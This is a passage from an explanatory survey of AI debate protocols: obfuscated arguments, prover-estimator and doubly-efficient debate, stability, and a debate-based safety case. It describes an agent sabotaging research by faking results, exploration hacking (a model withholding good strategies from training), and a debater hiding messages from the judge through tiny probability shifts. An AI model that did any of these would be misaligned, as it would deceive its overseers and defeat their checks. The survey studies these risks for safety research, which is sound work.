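The liar could try all nine false digits in separate games and won if any of them succeeded, so the honest player's advantage did not come just from narrowing the choice from ten digits to two. Much of the advantage came from the commitment, which added 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. A liar who can change the story during the debate is harder to catch, and OpenAI later added cross-examination rules to its debates with people to address a similar problem.

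The liar did best by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because players could reveal only bright pixels. If honest players could also have revealed dark pixels, they could have refuted the lie by showing one where an 8 needs a stroke. Ought's opponents faced a similar difficulty because they were limited to quotations.

The experiment is a limited test of the single-path argument. The players searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, rather than learning to debate, so the results show what happens when play is close to perfect. The judge also weighed the six pixels together as pieces of evidence, and no one split a claim into sub-claims.

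### How much the judge has to read

A judge who checks one leaf still has to be told which one. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, identifying a leaf takes 10 bits, because $4^5=2^{10}$. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds on this observation to define debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

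Their basic method applies to any calculation that a circuit of simple logic gates can perform. One expert writes down the output of every gate. The opponent then names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If the circuit has $s$ gates, the judge reads about $\log_2 s$ bits to learn which gate the opponent means, and three more for that gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

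$$\log_2 s+3,$$

which is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

The same method can be applied to the judge's own work. One expert writes out the calculation that determines who won the debate, and the other points to a mistake in it, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate and work out the winner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

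They say that a question a million bits long would take only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is a minimum for problems in which any bit of the question can affect the answer, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\approx 20$, and the number needed may be higher. If working out who won takes a circuit with a trillion gates, the method above uses about 43 bits, which is still very little reading. Letting the judge read bits at random would lower the minimum by at most about three bits.

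This saving shifts work to the experts, because one of them has to write down the output of every gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the experts have unlimited computing power. They leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading, and what happens when nobody can write down how the judge reaches a decision, as is the case with any human judge.

### If the opponent has to guess

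The single-path argument assumes that the claim has a tree the judge can check, that the judge is right about the leaf or step at the end of the path, and that the opponent can find a false sub-claim at every level. The opponent's misses compound across levels. An opponent who finds the false sub-claim 90% of the time at each level reaches a false leaf in a five-level tree only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. At 80% per level, this falls to 33%.

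An opponent who can't tell which of four sub-claims is false and picks at random at each of five levels may have only a $1/4^5$ chance, or one in 1,024, of ending at a false leaf. That is no better than choosing a leaf at random. Checking one path saves the judge work only because the opponent can identify the false sub-claim at each level.

Guessing works better when a claim can be true even if some of its sub-claims are false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most of the relevant papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the expert says that 66 support the assumption. If it is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, so the expert is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of finding an error.

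Li and colleagues write $\rho$ for the sensitivity of a claim to errors in its sub-claims. It is about 4 in this example. An opponent who samples sub-claims in the right proportions has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false one at each level, and reaches a false leaf with probability at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho=4$ and five levels, the chance that one debate catches a false claim is again one in 1,024, but the full tree has $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, leaves. Repeating the debate about 3,100 times would give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. That is a lot of debates for a human judge, though far fewer than the number of checks needed to cover every leaf.

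If the expert says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the claim, and the opponent's chance of finding it may be as low as one in 50. Li and colleagues therefore let the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to such errors. This rule seems reasonable for evidence that people have to weigh, but it would also exclude a long argument in which every part is essential. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats the judge's answers as a black box, so further progress would require some knowledge of how people judge.

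### Does debate need a checkable tree?

In the discussion under Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the assumption that a checkable tree exists. The strong form is that a person can answer any question either directly or by splitting it into sub-questions and combining the answers. The weak form requires only that a tree exists which the person could check, even if they could never have written it. Shah thinks debate needs only the weak form and debaters who can find the tree.

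Demski wants to defend debate without either form. He assumes instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it, and that bad defeaters have defeaters too. In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and the first replies that a friend would take the kitten. The AIs don't split the question into parts, and each statement only has to withstand the next objection.

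This defence covers fewer problems than the single-path argument. Demski's judge evaluates each statement on its merits, so the first answer has to be something the judge could check if nobody were being misleading. That covers problems like those in NP. The later turns correct the judge's mistakes but don't expand the range of problems the judge can check. Demski also doubts that a judge should accept claims about enormous calculations until somebody disputes them, as the PSPACE argument requires.

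Shah replied that Demski's assumption does produce a checkable tree. The tree would support an answer by showing that the best objection to it fails, support that claim by answering the best reply to it, and so on. Demski answered that a way to expose bad arguments does not supply a good argument for every correct answer. If Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates but no evidence of it survives, "fish" is the correct answer to what he ate that day, but no tree could establish it. Shah had meant answers that somebody could justify, and conceded that Demski's assumption does not imply the weak form.

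Demski had proposed giving a debater one point for a convincing objection and taking two from the opponent, so that a losing debater would rather concede than keep arguing. Shah pointed out that this could also discourage an honest debater from arguing if they expect a dishonest but convincing reply. If every honest argument has such a reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can reliably favour honesty. Demski accepted that his rule would help only under rather strange assumptions.

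I think Demski is right that debate could be useful without a checkable tree, because exposing a bad argument is valuable even when nobody can prove the right answer.

The single-path argument, by contrast, requires the path to end at something the judge can check. Demski describes a debater who avoids this by defending $2+2=5$ with the claim that $2+3=6$, which the debater could defend by claiming that $2+4=7$, and so on without end. Shah prefers rules that make each side attack the other's argument, so that an honest expert with a finite tree eventually brings the dispute to a leaf. Real debates also have a length limit, so the tree must be shallow enough to fit, and Shah thought that presumably not every question has such a tree.

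## Large arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

An opponent can know that a root claim is false without knowing which part of the argument for it is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest experts could often put opponents in this position in debates between people, and that the researchers' improved rules did not prevent it.

An obfuscated argument is a large argument for a claim that both experts know to be false. Only a few of its steps are flawed, and neither expert knows which. The honest expert can truthfully say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but the judge still doesn't know which steps to check.

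Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate might take more computation than the experts have. The new findings in 2020 were that people ran into the problem in ordinary language, and that the dishonest play was hard to tell from honest play.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano imagine two experts who disagree about whether RSA-2048 is prime.

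The honest expert says that it does, based on the result of such a test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies these numbers correctly. The dishonest expert picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$ and none above $X$.

The honest expert knows that at least one of these two statements is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could also factor RSA-2048. The experts who disagreed about the number of primes up to a million could count the primes in each half, so they always knew which half to dispute next. To reach a factor of RSA-2048, the honest expert would have to guess the correct half of the remaining range about 1,000 times in a row.

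The dishonest expert can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its steps must be wrong but it is impossible to say which. In both cases the judge has an argument too long to check in full, one expert who defends it and one who disputes it. If the judge checks a few steps, those steps will always be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a judge. The honest expert could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, it probably has none, whereas a failure to find a factor is hardly evidence that no factor exists. The problem remains when the honest expert can't convince the judge of such a difference, perhaps because the expert knows it only from long experience. Mathematicians have also believed some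 incorrect proofs for years, so a lack of known mistakes is not always reassuring.

### What the physics arguments looked like

Barnes and Christiano believed that obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying, and published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these argument trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by examining every claim.

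Researchers looked for signs that would identify obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument may differ from the expert's real reasons for believing the conclusion, but so may an honest one, because honest experts have to replace their intuitions and shortcuts with steps that a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments are also long and fail if any one of many claims is false, but honest arguments can be like this too.

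For comparison, Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out some honest arguments about the same kind of problem. Two of these had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument tree expanded. The largest disagreement about a claim at the bottom of a tree was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest expert, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

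Small disagreements like this can add up to a large one. Suppose that an argument needs 30 claims to be true and that doubts about them are independent. Someone who gives each claim a 96% chance of being true should give the whole argument a chance of

$$0.96^{30}\approx 29\%.$$

Even at 99% per claim, the figure is only 74%. Two experts can therefore disagree completely about the root claim while hardly disagreeing about any claim the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano's scoring rule doesn't help much, because if a disputed claim is true, an expert who said 100% scores only $\log_2(1/0.96)$, or 0.06 bits, more than one who said 96%.

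Honest arguments can also fail for mundane reasons. Another honest tree had more than 20 claims but reached the bottom of only one branch. The honest side would probably have lost if the debate had gone to one particular claim, because the person who wrote it had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available.

Barnes and Christiano attribute the length of these arguments to how experts know things. A physicist relies on concepts that simplify a problem, and trusts them after seeing them work many times. Explaining the answer without those concepts can take a very long argument. Its structure may have little to do with how the physicist thinks, so the physicist's skill doesn't help much in finding a mistake. This matters for AI systems because a model may also learn concepts that its judges don't have.

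### Why a few random checks are not enough

Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed, and the judge checks ten steps at random. The chance of finding the flaw is $10/1{,}000$, or 1%. If the judge thought beforehand that the argument was as likely to be sound as to contain this one flaw, ten good steps should raise the probability that it is sound only to

$$\frac{1}{1+0.99}\approx 50.3\%.$$

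A 95% chance of finding the flaw takes 950 checks.

The same ten checks provide much stronger evidence if the conclusion would survive a few mistakes. Suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong. The judge then has at least a 65% chance of finding a bad step when the conclusion is false. If all ten checked steps are good, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to at least 74%.

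Barnes and Christiano conclude that it may be safe to trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a mistake. The argument must either be small enough to search or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believe people can't justify many important decisions with either kind of argument.

This greatly weakens the theoretical guarantees for debate. The PSPACE result assumes experts with unlimited computing power, and cross-examination extends it to a larger class called NEXP. If the experts are limited to polynomial computation, Barnes and Christiano expect debate to be reliable only for problems in MA. These are roughly the problems whose answers a judge can check by reading one expert's proof and making some random choices.

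They suggested looking for a restricted kind of argument in which experts can reliably find flaws. Later protocols do this in different ways. As an alternative, they suggested finding reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data, so that the model would not have to justify every conclusion by argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

If the experts have the resources to examine every step, they can find any flaw. Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023, is based on this idea. The name refers to limits on the work of both the experts and the judge.

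Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a version for calculations that involve chance or human judgment. One expert claims that the calculation outputs "yes" at least two thirds of the time. At each step, this expert states the probability of the next result, given the earlier results it depends on, and a random draw with that probability fixes the result. The opponent can stop the debate at any step by disputing the stated probability. The judge then samples that step many times and compares the average with the expert's figure.

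The number of samples does not depend on how long the calculation is. It is

$$192\,d^2\ln 100,\qquad d=\lceil 150K\rceil,$$

where $K$ measures how strongly small errors in individual steps can affect the final result. With $K=1$, this comes to about 20 million samples of one step. A computer might manage that, but no group of people could give 20 million answers to settle one dispute. Constants in proofs are often much larger than practice requires, so a real version might need far fewer.

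A more basic drawback is that the experts have to write out everything. If the dispute is about a large computer program, its author must document how and why each part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. For a claim tree of width $q$ and depth $d$, the judge may have to answer only one question, but the experts' work grows with the number of leaves, $q^d$. Li and colleagues call this infeasible in most cases. The main advantage of following a single path is that nobody has to write out the rest of the tree, and this method loses it.

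### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate still follows a single path through the argument, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The method first appeared in June 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. The expert who defends an answer is called the prover, and the opponent is called the estimator.

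1. The prover says whether the root claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what this implies for the claim above. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
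5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the process repeats from step 2. At the bottom of the tree, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

In ordinary debate, a dishonest expert benefits when nobody can locate the flaw in their argument. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator benefits instead, because the prover has to locate an error in the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose that a false root claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every sub-claim then has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a sub-claim at random, says that 90% is too low and asks the judge, the prover's average gain is

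$$0.9\times(1-0.9)+0.1\times(0-0.9)=0.$$

The estimator has rejected the root claim without having to find the flaw.

However, a dishonest estimator can give the same answer when all ten sub-claims are true. An honest prover can pick any of them, say that 90% is too low and gain 0.1, but the estimator has made an error ten times as large by giving a true root claim a probability of zero. The rules compensate by making points worth more at each lower level. This works only if a large error about a claim always comes with more than a tiny error about at least one of its sub-claims.

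Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability. Suppose that each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however the errors depend on each other. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{the answer to the claim above changes})\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ is better. For example, an expert may claim that a drug works because two thirds of the studies support it. To overturn the majority, at least a sixth of all the studies would have to be among those wrongly counted in support. As a share of the supporting studies, that is

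$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac{1}{4}.$$

If the errors fall evenly on the supporting studies, each is wrong with probability 1/4 and the majority is certain to change, so $\rho=4$.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The guarantee has one part for honest provers and another for dishonest ones. An honest prover must know the answer to every sub-claim that might come up and have a stable way of splitting each claim. In a tree of depth $d$, such a prover earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however much computing power the estimator has. Against any prover, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

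$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

The error term $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, but the estimator's computation grows as $1/\eta^2$. With $\rho=4$ and depth 3, a prover who is always right earns about 0.0039, and one who is right 90% of the time earns at most about 0.0035 plus $\eta$. Telling them apart requires an $\eta$ smaller than 0.0004.

The limit on dishonest provers holds even without stability. A prover who can find only an unstable split loses on average, even when the root claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting false claims, since the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. But this choice excludes much careful reasoning, such as a proof that fails if any line is wrong. They suggest that experts could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate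 only for questions where people weigh many pieces of evidence.

The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't tell them apart from the truth. The proof constructs such an estimator by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them whenever the prover could exploit an error. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can follow this procedure when the answers are unknown. The proof shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find it.

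Even the limited size can be very large. With $q$ sub-claims per claim, it grows as $q\,2^{3q}$, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false answers. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 4,096 for four sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99. This guarantee is practical only when each claim has a few sub-claims, but the best examples of stability involve a lot of evidence for one claim.

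The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, and the estimator has to adapt to the particular prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training the estimator for several rounds each time the prover changes. The first version of their main theorem mistakenly defined stability by the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses each sub-claim's overall probability, as above.

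### Sampling the sub-claims that could matter

In the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, the opponent either shows that the expert's split is too sensitive to small errors or samples one sub-claim for the next round, as in their example about statistical assumptions. The opponent doesn't have to estimate probabilities of truth. The protocol's measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is mathematically equivalent to $\rho$ in prover-estimator debate.

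To sample well, the opponent gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that could overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The opponent chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest sum over all sub-claims, $\rho$, and then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the claim is false, the errors in its support have a total weight of at least 1, so the chance of picking one of them is at least $1/\rho$.

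In the example with 66 of 99 papers in support, where overturning the majority takes 17 errors, a weight of 1/17 for each supporting paper is enough. The total is

$$\rho=\frac{66}{17}\approx 3.9.$$

This agrees with the value of 4 for two thirds of a large collection. With only 50 papers in support, one error is enough, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and $\rho=50$.

The same reasoning explains why sampling saves no work under the weakest-link rule. If a claim needs all $q$ of its sub-claims to be true, a single false one overturns it, so every sub-claim needs a weight of 1 and $\rho=q$. The guaranteed chance of catching a false root claim in a tree of depth $d$ is then $1/q^d$, the same as the chance of picking the one false leaf at random.

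The table compares trees of depth 3 in which every claim has the same kind of support.

| Support for each claim | $\rho$ | Leaves | Guaranteed chance of a catch per debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 in support | about 4 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 in support | 50 | 970,299 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | 1 in 970,299 |
| All 4 must be true | 4 | 64 | 1 in 64 |

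In the tree with 66 supporting papers per claim, the measure of how hard it is to find an error becomes $4^3=64$ instead of $99^3=970{,}299$. About 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a false root claim. A stable argument for a false claim must contain many errors, so an expert who wants to mislead can't rely on one well-hidden flaw.

These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong at random. An honest expert then loses 1% of debates, and an expert whose false claim has a 1 in 64 chance of exposure loses about 2.5%. Over 190 debates, the honest expert loses roughly two and the other expert roughly five, so rejecting a claim after a single loss would be too harsh. At depth 5 the rates are 1.0% and 1.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. The judge's error rate therefore has to be well below $1/\rho^d$. If the tree is too deep to meet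 this condition, it is of little use even if every split is stable.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger in some ways than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question, not just on average. Each side also does best by playing honestly whatever the other side does, so the opponent doesn't have to adapt to a particular expert. An honest expert has to know the answers, but the opponent only has to understand how the sub-claims support the claim.

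### The limit on doing better

Li and colleagues state their limit on rival protocols as a minimum number of questions for the judge. Suppose that every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and that a protocol must reach the right verdict with probability $1-\delta$, whether the root claim is true or false. The number of questions $m$ that it needs to ask the judge satisfies

$$m\ge(1-2\delta)\,\rho^d.$$

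Reaching 95% reliability with $\rho=4$ and depth 3 takes at least 58 questions. If every claim needs 99 true sub-claims, the minimum is about 873,000. This minimum applies even if the opponent is honest and can see the entire tree.

The proof assumes that each leaf is a different question for the judge. It also treats the judge as a black box, so the only way to learn the judge's answer is to ask. If the opponent could work out some answers without asking, fewer questions might be enough. In complexity theory, stronger protocols become possible when the checker can examine how a calculation works. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could examine human judgment in the same way, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

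Despite this limit, checking one path may be enough when an opponent can recognise the false sub-claim, as in the dispute over the number of primes. But it is hard to know in advance whether an opponent will be able to do so for a new argument.

### What else has to hold

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to show before relying on such a protocol. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period in a sealed data centre and sends out a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre.

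The argument that the agent is safe rests on four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low during use because training by debate continues, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Besides stability, the second claim needs the judge's answers to be accurate enough. Random mistakes tend to average out in training, but the agent would learn to exploit a shared bias. An expert might also use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims, so that each could look fine to the judge who sees it although together they establish nothing. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent. Some true claims may have no step-by-step argument, because people know them only from experience.

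The first claim raises a problem that better debate rules alone can't solve. A model might deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, such as giving a good counter-argument that it is hiding from people. Training would then never reinforce those strategies. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to reliably rule it out.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are errors, it makes about ten errors. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as if the agent chose it to do as much damage as possible, so the claim holds only if successful sabotage takes clearly more than ten bad actions. This reasoning doesn't apply when a single mistake could be catastrophic. They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques, and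 they had no evidence for the stability assumption.

Holland and colleagues add that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the judge learns from a debate, because an expert may have many honest ways to win and can choose the one that serves another purpose. In their example, an expert proving that a bridge is unsafe can select evidence that also subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause.

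They work this out for doubly-efficient debate. The expert raises or lowers every reported probability by $\Delta$, depending on the hidden message. If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, with $d$ as in the formula for the judge's samples, the expert wins about as often as it would without these shifts. Over $T$ steps, the amount the judge could learn about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, up to the whole message. With $K=1$, the largest such shift is about 0.0004, so $\Delta^2T$ would reach 1 after a few million steps.

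Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent object to a consistent drift over many steps. Checking a run of $W$ steps together can reveal shifts about $\sqrt{W}$ times smaller than checking one step can, but it gives the judge more work. Their result measures how much information gets through, not whether it misleads anyone. The result is most relevant when readers will use a debate for more than its verdict.

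### Tests with language models

The guarantees for these protocols come from proofs, and neither Brown-Cohen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report an experiment with language models. Buhl and colleagues list basic questions that experiments must answer, including whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice as predicted and whether instability is a real problem. Most experiments they knew of in 2025 used simple debates with few levels, which would give a large obfuscated argument little room to develop.

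In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate by using reinforcement learning to train language models to play it. The models did not learn the behaviour the theory predicts. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into a pattern of play that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one. Better training might still succeed, but the only direct evidence from language models so far is unfavourable.
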